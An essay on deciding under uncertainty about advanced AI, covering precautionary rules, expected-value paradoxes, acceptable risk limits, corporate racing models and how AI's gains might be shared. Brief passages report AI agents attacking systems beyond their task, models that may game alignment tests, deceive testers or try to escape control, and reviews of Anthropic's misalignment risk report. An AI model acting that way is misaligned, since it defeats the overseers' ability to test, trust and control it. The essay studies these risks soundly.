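During a pause, companies can use their chips to serve customers or study safety. But they could move those chips back to research afterwards, so progress could still accelerate suddenly. For long international agreements, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. It considers this less important for a national slowdown, which would end before as much unused capacity had built up.

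Enforcement could also put too much power in a few hands. Bostrom fears that a strong system of control could push the world in a more totalitarian direction. Some rules carry more of this risk than others. A rule on what share of computing power companies give to customers sets the same share for every company, and auditors can check it. A cap on existential risk follows the danger more closely, but it depends on the assessors' judgment, so a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this weakness in its preferred rule and suggests starting with simpler ones.

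## How should one decide when the odds are unknown?

Jones, Bostrom and Gan all include a probability of catastrophe in their models, but none of them claims to know what it is. Their results are useful to someone who has an estimate of the risk, but much less so to someone who has no idea whether it is closer to 1% or 20%.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses "risk" only for decisions where people know the probabilities, as in roulette. Under "uncertainty" they know the possible outcomes but have no precise or meaningful probabilities for them, and under "ignorance" they cannot list the outcomes. Advanced AI is mostly a case of uncertainty, probably with some ignorance.

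### Neither outcome has a track record

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting how many houses burn down each year. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance of abundance or catastrophe. It is therefore inconsistent to dismiss extinction as speculative while relying on a cure for ageing, or the reverse. Both forecasts assume that AI will become far better than people at research and planning. The forecast of abundance also assumes that bottlenecks will be overcome, while the forecast of extinction assumes that the systems will pursue the wrong goals.

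Advocates can answer that new technologies have made people richer many times and have never wiped them out. This record is good evidence about benefits but weak evidence about extinction, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it.

Some defenders of precaution would give evidence of harm extra weight. Harris and Holm object that anyone who keeps discounting the evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply to this objection, which is to hold scientists and regulators to different standards because scientists want the truth and regulators want to avoid harm. Similarly, a walker can decide not to eat a mushroom while believing that it is probably edible.

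More facts about today's systems may not do much to settle disagreements about AI risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides differed mostly over forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, and rarely over current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with each new danger, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible.

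### How good is the evidence that risk is low?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a detailed attempt to show that a company's models are safe enough. It states its main claims in words rather than numbers. It describes severe, undetected misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If "very unlikely" means 1% and the safeguards work 70% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is at most 0.3%. If the words mean 5% and 60%, it could be as high as 2%. Both readings seem fair, but their upper limits differ almost sevenfold.

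The evaluation group METR reviewed the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

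METR's agreement is based on the model being too weak to overpower humanity, and a model that weak is very probably too weak to end ageing as well. This evidence therefore cannot reassure anyone about the much stronger systems that are supposed to bring abundance.

METR has also examined the risk that AI will speed up its own development. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" risk rating and had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic gave METR much more access for the August edition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check little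 of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

Anthropic itself has become less sure. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and its best tests of automated research have become too easy to measure further progress. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the problem is more general, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even over a few months, since AI might suddenly start to improve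 itself much faster.

### Three rules, three answers

A small example with invented numbers helps compare decision rules. Suppose a future without advanced AI is worth 0 points, abundance 100, ordinary progress 10 and catastrophe −900. People can launch AI now, never launch it, or do safety research for some years first. Waiting reduces any benefit by a fifth. If AI would be catastrophic, the research reveals this nine times out of ten and people call off the launch, so the average loss in that case is 90 points.

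| | If AI brings abundance | If AI brings ordinary progress | If AI brings catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 100 | 10 | −900 |
| Wait | 80 | 8 | −90 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Expected value* requires probabilities. With a 50% chance of abundance, 49% of ordinary progress and 1% of catastrophe, going now is the best choice under this rule because it is worth 45.9 points, compared with 43.0 for waiting and 0 for never launching.

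The *maximin* rule is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad, regardless of probabilities. Never launching has a worst result of 0, compared with −900 and −90 for the other two options, so it is the maximin choice.

*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far a result falls short of the best one in the same column. Never launching carries a regret of 100 points if launching would have brought abundance. Waiting carries at most 90 points and launching now can carry 900, so waiting is the choice under this rule.

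If the chance of abundance stays at 50%, waiting has the highest expected value when the chance of catastrophe is between 1.4% and about 45%. People who agree only that the risk is between 2% and 40% would therefore not need a better estimate to choose waiting. This assumes that waiting is as effective as it is in the example. If the research revealed nothing, waiting would only delay the benefits.

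Each of the other two rules has a serious fault. Suppose one option gives 6 or 7 points and another gives 5 or 15. Maximin selects the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of giving 15. Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account, which is why Chisholm and Clarke prefer it for precaution, but this also allows an extravagant promise to determine what it recommends. If abundance were worth 10,000 points in the example and waiting still meant losing a fifth of it, the largest regret from waiting would be 2,000, and the rule would recommend going ahead now even if catastrophe were 99% likely.

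### When is it reasonable to look only at the worst case?

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only where four conditions hold. He based three of them on John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue about justice, and added the requirement that the threats be realistic.

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
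- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
- The other choices could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic threats.

AI meets the condition about probabilities fairly well, because even the best evidence can establish so little. Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome. It is more controversial whether extinction is a realistic threat, but a threat can be credible even if its probability is unknown. David Resnik, who defends another version of precaution, asks for scientific reasons to take a threat seriously, such as coherence with other knowledge or analogy with known cases. AI agents have now been observed attacking systems outside their task, which provides some reasons of this kind, though LeCun would still disagree.

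The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Without superintelligence, a healthy and comfortable person can expect ordinary economic growth, gradually improving medicine and help from existing AI. On Jones's curve with γ = 2, such a person already has six sevenths of the welfare that infinite wealth could bring, so the condition roughly holds. It does not hold for a family without clean water, and it plainly does not hold for a patient with an incurable cancer, whose guaranteed minimum is death within months.

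Jonathan Aldred instead thinks the condition applies when some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. This is convincing if the gain is a bigger house. But if the gain is better medicine, years of life are at stake on both sides, and it is hard to see why years lost to disease could never be compared with years lost to AI. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* criticizes Rawls for needing special assumptions about psychology to show that rational people would choose maximin. With AI, those assumptions fit some people and not others, so maximin cannot settle the matter for everybody.

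The condition is easier to meet if the cautious choice is to wait a few years, because for most people that only delays the benefits. But the later launch could still fail.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's rule captures what people mean by precaution, and looks instead at the varied practices of navigation. A captain in fog, for instance, can slow down and post a lookout, and does not have to choose between full speed and staying in port.

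*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes between people who focus on the worst case because they dislike unknown probabilities and people who do so because they generally give bad outcomes more weight. If researchers established that the risk was 1%, the first group should become less cautious, but the second might still refuse the risk.

### Precaution against both dangers

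The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a less rigid rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). Under this rule, regulators should take special measures against a catastrophic worst case even when they cannot reliably estimate its probability. But they should also consider how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by guarding against it.

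AI is an obvious candidate for Sunstein's principle, because extinction is much worse than almost anything else regulators deal with. The benefits lost would depend on the measure. Outside testing of new models might delay cures by weeks, while a permanent ban might prevent some of them. The principle therefore strongly supports testing and gives reasonable support to a short pause, but a ban would need a much better argument.

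Sunstein also objects that stronger forms of precaution forbid inaction as well as action. A world that refuses advanced AI might suffer a pandemic or a nuclear war that AI could have prevented, so in the example above, "never" could also result in −900. So could waiting, if we count the one case in ten where the research misses the danger separately instead of averaging it with the others. All three options would then have the same worst result, and maximin would rank them equally.

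Defenders of precaution can reply that two possible catastrophes need not be equally credible. But comparing them requires at least rough probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. A more practical reply is to look for measures that help against both. Chisholm and Clarke recommend "dual purpose" policies, which do some good even if they fail at their main task. Faster vaccine production, for example, would protect people from natural pandemics as well as from viruses designed with AI.

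Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit that uses worst-case reasoning more selectively. Their regulator assigns a probability to the technology being good or bad, and assumes the worst only about the firm's motives and private knowledge. This seems more sensible than assuming the worst about everything. The regulator still needs a starting probability, but a cautious regulator can revise a poor one before the technology has gone far.

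### When the expected loss has no limit

Expected value has a different problem if very bad outcomes are not rare enough. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), and his result is often called the dismal theorem.

Weitzman imagined a society that has to estimate from limited data how much its future consumption might vary. The data cannot rule out a very wide range, so the probability of extreme losses shrinks only slowly as the losses get larger, which statisticians call a fat tail. An extra unit of consumption also becomes more valuable as people approach having nothing. If its value rises faster than the probability falls, the expected value of one more unit in the future is infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost everything today to secure it.

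A simplified example shows how an expected loss can grow without limit. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening. Half of all disasters halve consumption, a quarter cut it to a quarter, an eighth to an eighth, and so on. On Jones's curve with γ = 2, these disasters reduce welfare by 1, 3 and 7 points. Weighted by probability, these losses add 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.00875 to the expected loss. Each further step adds almost 0.01, and there are infinitely many steps, so the total has no limit. If each deeper disaster were ten times rarer than the one before, the total would be small.

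However, the infinite total comes from outcomes that the curve treats as far worse than death. Death counts as 0 and welfare today is 6, so if nothing could be worse than death, a 1% chance of disaster could lower expected welfare by at most 0.06 points. The theorem therefore does not prove that the chance of extinction outweighs every benefit, at least for people now alive. Weitzman accepted that a real society would set some limit on its losses. He concluded, more usefully, that the answer then depends heavily on where that limit is and how fat the tail is, neither of which can be learned from the data.

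The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions: the tail must be very fat, welfare must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and society must be unable to learn of the danger and respond in time. He added that the same reasoning would apply to asteroids and many other conceivable disasters, and a society cannot spend nearly all its income on each of them.

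Nordhaus is right that an infinite expected loss does not help set priorities. His point about learning is less reassuring for AI than for the climate. Governments can watch temperatures rise over decades and change their policies, but if AI began to improve itself rapidly, they might have only months to respond.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Maximizing expected value can lead to strange choices even when every outcome has a finite value. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a tiny chance of a sufficiently large payoff can outweigh any ordinary benefit.

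In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep this promise. The expected gain is still 100 happy days, which Pascal values more than his wallet, so he hands it over.

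*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows that every way of handling very small probabilities, including ignoring them, has a drawback. Suppose a person is certain to live another ten years. A stranger offers to make the remaining life ten times as long, in return for cutting the chance of getting it by a thousandth of its current value. That looks like a very good deal, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 10,000 such deals, the person has one chance in about 22,000 of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die immediately. Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every deal reckless. They call someone who stops timid, because that person must at some point refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to hold that each deal improves on the one before but the last does not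 improve on the first, which makes it hard to rank options at all.

Critics usually accuse people who worry about extinction of fanaticism, which means letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff decide the matter, and sometimes they are right. Multiplying a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk by 10<sup>16</sup> future lives gives ten million expected lives, however poor the evidence for the reduction. But arguments based on promises of abundance can have the same flaw. On Jones's curve with log utility, infinite consumption has infinite value, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would justify almost certain extinction. An opponent could answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance that AI tortures people forever. Calculating the expected value then means subtracting one infinity from another, which has no defined result.

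A ceiling on welfare, like the one in Jones's curve with γ = 2, removes the problem but introduces some timidity. It also makes the most extravagant promises much less persuasive.

None of this is a reason to ignore a risk of 5% or 10%. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that, and nobody considers it a case of Pascal's mugging. The benefits shouldn't be ignored either, if advocates can support a reasonable probability that they will arrive.

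### Fixed limits on risk

Scott Aaronson avoids some of these difficulties by setting a limit directly. In his 2023 blog post *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?*, he defines his "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he puts it at up to 2%. How much risk those answers justify depends on how much a person values knowledge, and a computer scientist may value it more than most. Aaronson also hopes that AI will protect humanity from other dangers, which could persuade almost anyone to accept some risk if those dangers are large enough.

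Häggström warned that people could use such an allowance repeatedly. If 35 independent releases each had a 2% risk of causing extinction, humanity would have only a 49% chance of surviving them all (0.98<sup>35</sup>). To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could have a risk of only about 0.058%.

The risks may not be independent, though. If one hidden flaw would make either all 35 models deadly or none of them, the total risk is still 2%, and surviving the first release would mean the rest are safe too. The truth probably lies between these two cases. Each new model is also more capable than the last, so a safe release is limited evidence about the next one.

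Other industries have much stricter numbers, although they measure different things:

| What the limit covers | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI (Aaronson) | 20,000 in a million |
| An accident killing 50 or more people, per year (British safety regulator) | 200 in a million |
| Serious damage to a reactor core, per reactor per year (American nuclear goal) | 100 in a million |
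| One type of catastrophic aircraft failure, per flight hour (American aviation rules) | 0.001 in a million |

The aviation figure came from accident records. Aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore aimed for one accident per ten million flight hours from all system failures combined. They assumed that an aircraft might have 100 possible failures of this kind, which left one accident per billion flight hours for each. AI developers cannot copy this calculation because they have no comparable record.

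Nuclear engineers have had to rely more on theory. They estimate the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. But at least five power reactors worldwide have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. That is about one meltdown every 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the rate in the American goal. Three of the five were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled equipment meant to provide independent protection. Even with decades of data on the parts, a calculated risk can be too low because one event can make several safeguards fail together.

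Applying the British limit to extinction would also lead to an odd result. A one-in-5,000 yearly chance of fifty deaths amounts to 0.01 expected deaths a year. For eight billion deaths, the same expected loss would allow a yearly chance of about one in 800 billion, a standard that no country with nuclear weapons comes near meeting. Advocates can also argue that people should accept more risk from AI than from a chemical plant because AI promises far more. This is a good argument for a higher limit, but it does not justify one as high as 2%.

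The closest precedent is probably the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied this and found it very unlikely, though they still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, later reportedly said that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, disputed that anyone had calculated such a probability. Aaronson's limit is more than 6,000 times higher than the one attributed to Compton.

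A limit on risk is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 0.058% takes about 5,200 independent trials without a failure, and nobody can repeat a trial that might kill everyone. Tests on weaker systems could help, but Häggström notes that they work only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive its testers, which is part of what the tests are meant to find out.

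Häggström would therefore make developers show before release that the risk is small. The 1998 Wingspread statement, a well-known version of the precautionary principle, similarly puts the burden of proof on those who propose a new activity. Under such a rule, a company that cannot tell whether its system carries a 0.1% risk or a 10% risk would not be allowed to launch it. The company could fairly object that no evidence may ever be enough, which would make the rule a permanent ban. Regulators could partly answer this objection by stating in advance what evidence they would accept, but neither they nor the companies yet know what that would be.

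## Who bears the risk and who gets the gains?

Extinction would kill everyone, but abundance could reach people very unequally. A person's gains from AI would depend on what they own, where they live, how old they are and what their government does. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) give the example of a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. She faces the same risk as the people who build it, so by their reasoning fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits.

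People who would gain less from AI also have reason to accept less risk. On the log-utility curve from Jones's model, a person's welfare is now 6. A 55-fold rise in income lifts it to 10, so the gamble breaks even at a risk of 40%, since 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6. Doubling income lifts welfare only to 6.7, so the break-even risk is about 10%.

| What success does to a person's income | Cutoff with log utility | Cutoff with γ = 2 |
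|---|---|---|
| rises 55-fold | 40% | 14% |
| doubles | 10% | 8% |
| stays the same or falls | none | none |

These figures leave out health, which can matter more than money. Suppose someone's income halves, but new medicine raises their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. On the log curve, they should still accept a risk of up to 25%.

Jones's wealth-only cutoffs assume that everyone's income grows at the same rate, so they are too high if most of the growth goes to a few owners. Suppose one person in ten gets the 55-fold rise and nobody else gains anything. Average income rises 6.4-fold, and if everyone shared that rise equally, they should accept a risk of 24%. But with the gains so concentrated, average welfare rises only from 6 to 6.4, which justifies a risk of about 6%, and nine people in ten have no financial reason to accept any risk.

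### Do the worst off gain most from speed?

Defenders of fast AI development can reply that caution is a luxury. Jones points out that poor people may be more willing to gamble, because extra income improves their lives more. Under log utility, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to the average American and 3.7 to someone who consumes a tenth as much. If AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, the poorer person should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 2.7%. The limit is 1.7% for the average American and 1.2% for someone ten times richer.

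Age divides people even more sharply. Bostrom's basic timing model shows this if the yearly risk of ordinary death is one in 1,000 at age 30 and doubles every eight years. If the risk of catastrophe from launching AI is 50% now and falls by a tenth each year, an 80-year-old who wants only to live as long as possible should prefer a launch in about 14 months, when the risk is 44%. A 30-year-old with the same goal should prefer to wait almost 22 years, until the risk has fallen to about 5%.

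Bostrom adds a moral argument for siding with the 80-year-old. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Old, sick and poor people are worse off than most and have the most to gain from an early launch, and many of them would not live to see a safer one. Giving their interests extra weight therefore makes the best launch date earlier. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so their younger age is not a reason for them to prefer a later date.

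The argument depends on how one decides who is badly off. The old come first if it is people with few years left, but the young do if it is people who have lived only a short time. Bostrom rejects the second measure. Suppose two people aged 10 and 20 will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The younger one does not seem to have a stronger claim. Bostrom prefers to compare whole lifespans, and he expects this would still favour the old in rich countries, since today's children can look forward to decades of medical progress.

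However, Bostrom compares the lives people would have without superintelligence. After a failed launch, children would be the worst off because they would have had the shortest lives. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out should give great weight to a five-year-old whom the launch kills, which is a reason to wait.

The argument also assumes that the gains would reach the people it appeals to. For the person who consumes a tenth of the American average, a guaranteed 55-fold rise in income would justify a 52% risk on the log curve, but a one-in-ten chance of that rise justifies only about 10%. The chance of benefiting matters less when the gain is a much longer life. In Bostrom's simplest model, even a one-in-ten chance of living another 1,400 years justifies a 77% risk, though that result depends on a cure for ageing.

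The history of HIV treatment shows that medical advances can reach very poor people, but that many may die waiting for them. Effective drug combinations reached patients in rich countries in 1996. By the end of 2003, about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them, though more than four million needed them. Cheap generic drugs and foreign aid later brought treatment to over 20 million Africans, but many others had already died. Anyone who counts the deaths from delaying AI by seven years should also count those from an equally long delay in delivering its discoveries.

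Income may be harder to spread than medicine. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital, such as computers and robots, and wages become a negligible share. Ownership of capital is far more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

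If foreigners own the machines in a country without its own AI industry, the income from them goes abroad. Growiec and colleagues note that this has the same effect on inequality at home as AI systems keeping the money for themselves. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that something like this is already happening, with workers in poorer countries doing much of the insecure work of preparing data while a few companies in rich countries capture the value. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI "will make a few people much richer and most people poorer".

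Hinton's prediction may be too gloomy. A family that owns no shares can still benefit if AI makes food and medicine cheaper, as many poor families have benefited from mobile phones without owning a phone company. But if the family's wages fall faster than prices, it ends up poorer. Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of which countries and people would profit, so the case for developing AI quickly to help the poor still lacks one of its main premises.

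### Why companies may accept more risk than society would

The leading AI companies have a great deal of money at stake. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June. According to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*, its investors include venture capital firms, asset managers and sovereign wealth funds such as Singapore's GIC. Some ordinary savers and citizens therefore have a small indirect stake. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's securities filing that month listed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, equal to about 13 years of revenue at that rate. A company that has promised to spend so much has to keep growing, and a long pause could ruin it.

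An AI disaster could kill members of the public, but a company can lose no more than everything it owns. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only once AI gets ahead of safety, and it would end both firms' profits forever. The model leaves out losses to anyone else.

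Suppose profits grow by 4% a year if both firms race and by 2% if both keep pace with safety research. In this model, racing is more profitable for both firms as long as the risk of disaster is below 2% a year. Jones's rule sets a much lower limit for society. If racing also added two percentage points to consumption growth, the average American should accept a yearly risk of only a sixth of that, or a third of 1%. So companies may take too much risk even when they cooperate perfectly.

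*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Four companies are racing to build AGI, and whoever wins has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 100 points. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 100. The winner can expect 40 − 60 = −20 points, and all four companies would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out alone still faces the catastrophe and can expect to lose 60 points, while one that stays in has a one-in-four chance of winning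 and can expect to lose only 50. Each company does better by racing, whatever its chief executive thinks of the danger.

This may explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also gives them a selfish reason to want rules. Bueno de Mesquita says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. One remedy in the model is to have fewer companies, but that would also leave the gains with fewer owners. A policy that lowers everyone's risk could therefore make the benefits more unequal.

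Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition might matter, using the AI Futures Project's scenario in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Each of three companies counts only a third of the danger it adds, but it keeps the whole advantage of arriving earlier. It will accept another month's delay only if that lowers the total danger (roughly, the percentage risk when risks are small) by at least

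N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much each month's lead improves a company's odds of winning (7.5%), and π is the share of the companies' future value that goes to the winner (one half). The sum is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 points. Under a rule that binds all the companies, 0.25 points would be enough to justify the delay, because no company would fall behind a rival.

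| Situation | Time to the final model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five competing companies | 15 months | 81% |
| Three competing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, no prize for arriving first | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies, common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

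The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. Gan sets κ so that three competing companies choose the scenario's speed. If full speed carried a risk below about 12%, no value of κ would lead them to choose it. The model is therefore useful mainly for comparing the rows. Even the last row does not show what would be best for society, because Gan's common rule maximises the companies' joint value and leaves out everyone else's losses.

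Safety rules that don't limit speed achieve less than one might hope. In September, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but includes no penalties or limits on speed. In Gan's model, raising every company's spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, partly because the companies respond by racing faster.

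The models differ on whether one company can slow the others down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too. Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, and that when one company slows down slightly, its rivals do the same only if the winner's prize is large enough. With three companies, the prize must be more than three times what each company would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up.

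Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about restraint when the danger is great. If the risk is low, their two firms always race. If it is high enough, racing stops being a stable outcome, because each firm would lose too much in a disaster. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Holding back also requires them to see each other's progress. A firm that can hide a new model until release can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that at high risk, firms want to stop only if their rivals do, and that when they cannot monitor each other well, each may keep racing in the hope that the other will quit first.

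### Promises to share the gains

Developers and governments could make the gamble fairer by committing in advance to share the gains. Nobody knows which companies or countries will win, so most of them would benefit from an agreement that works like insurance. Bostrom and colleagues add that sharing would be very cheap in a rich enough world. If the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output could pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. They also suggest that it may matter little whether an extremely rich country gives 0.1% or 10% of its output in foreign aid, as long as it gives some.

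That much growth would take more than a century at 3.5% a year and about 15 years at 30%. Wealth also doesn't guarantee generosity. Paying $1,000 a year to each of the poorest billion people would already cost less than 1% of world output. The United Nations set an aid target of 0.7% of national income in 1970, and rich countries as a group have never met it. So it matters who has promised to share the gains and whether anyone could enforce those promises.

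| Promise | Who must pay | What obliges them | Does it reach other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | companies that sign | a contract | yes, if the contract says so |
| OpenAI's former profit cap | investors, by giving up extra returns | agreements that OpenAI later replaced | only through its non-profit's grants |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | the foundation | charity law and its stated mission | only through its grants |
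| Founders' pledges | the founders | mostly their word | if they choose |
| Basic income | taxpayers | national law | not by default |
| Universal capital accounts | taxpayers or companies | national law | not by default |

Under a windfall clause, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. A clause might cover 20% of annual profits above 1% of world output (about $1.2 trillion). A company that made $2.4 trillion in profit would then owe $240 billion, or about $29 for each person alive. Signing such a clause costs little today because profits that large are unlikely, but no leading developer seems to have signed one.

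Such a clause might also slow the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* starts from the problem that companies may cut corners on safety to be first, and a smaller prize gives them less reason to hurry. In Gan's model, taking two thirds of the winner's prize would lower the risk from 75% to 49%, while taking only 20% would lower it much less.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything beyond the caps would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation now benefits from moderate success too, but most of an extreme windfall would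 go to other shareholders. The change also shows that a company can renegotiate its promise before the windfall arrives.

Dario Amodei wrote in January that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Sam Altman and Elon Musk have both signed the Giving Pledge, a public but legally unenforceable promise by very rich people to donate most of their fortunes. If Anthropic's founders owned a tenth of the company at its June value, 80% of their stake would be worth $77 billion. Shared equally among everyone in the world, that would be about $9 each. Spent on malaria prevention, it could save about 15 million lives if charities could keep saving a life for roughly $5,000. But the donors would choose who receives the money.

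Governments can use taxes to make people share their gains. Amodei has proposed a basic income, funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains, if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone investments. These are proposals to lawmakers and do not bind Anthropic. Growiec and colleagues point out that no country has yet adopted a permanent basic income.

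Alaska comes fairly close, having paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund, but politicians decide the size of the payment and have cut it to help balance the budget. Capital accounts may be harder to cut because people own the assets, and the payments grow automatically as capital becomes more valuable. Growiec and colleagues warn that ownership will soon become concentrated again if people can sell or accumulate these holdings.

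Both schemes are limited to a single country unless countries cooperate. Capital may move abroad if a government taxes it heavily, and a country with no AI companies has little AI capital to tax. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal to base companies' contributions on their sales in each country, which would let poorer countries collect something too. The amount would still depend on how much their citizens could afford to buy.

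Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares AI's benefits among its members, including developing countries, and gradually admits others that meet its standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. The girl in the village would bear the risk from the start, but she might have to wait for the benefits until her government qualified, because Azerbaijan is not a democracy.

### Paying for the risk

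Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who bear a risk from someone else's activity should receive compensation for the risk itself, especially where no one could pay them after the harm, as with extinction. Jones's figure of $100,000 per American for a 1% risk of death gives an idea of the amount. Paying that sum to all 340 million Americans would cost $34 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Anthropic's entire value in June would compensate them for an extinction risk of only about 0.03% and leave nothing for people in other countries.

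Companies could fairly answer that cures and cheaper goods are also a form of payment. Bostrom and colleagues themselves warn that charging innovators for every risk, without crediting them for benefits to others, could discourage useful experiments. But this answer works only for people whom the benefits actually reach. (Whether payment could replace consent is a separate question about the right to decide.)

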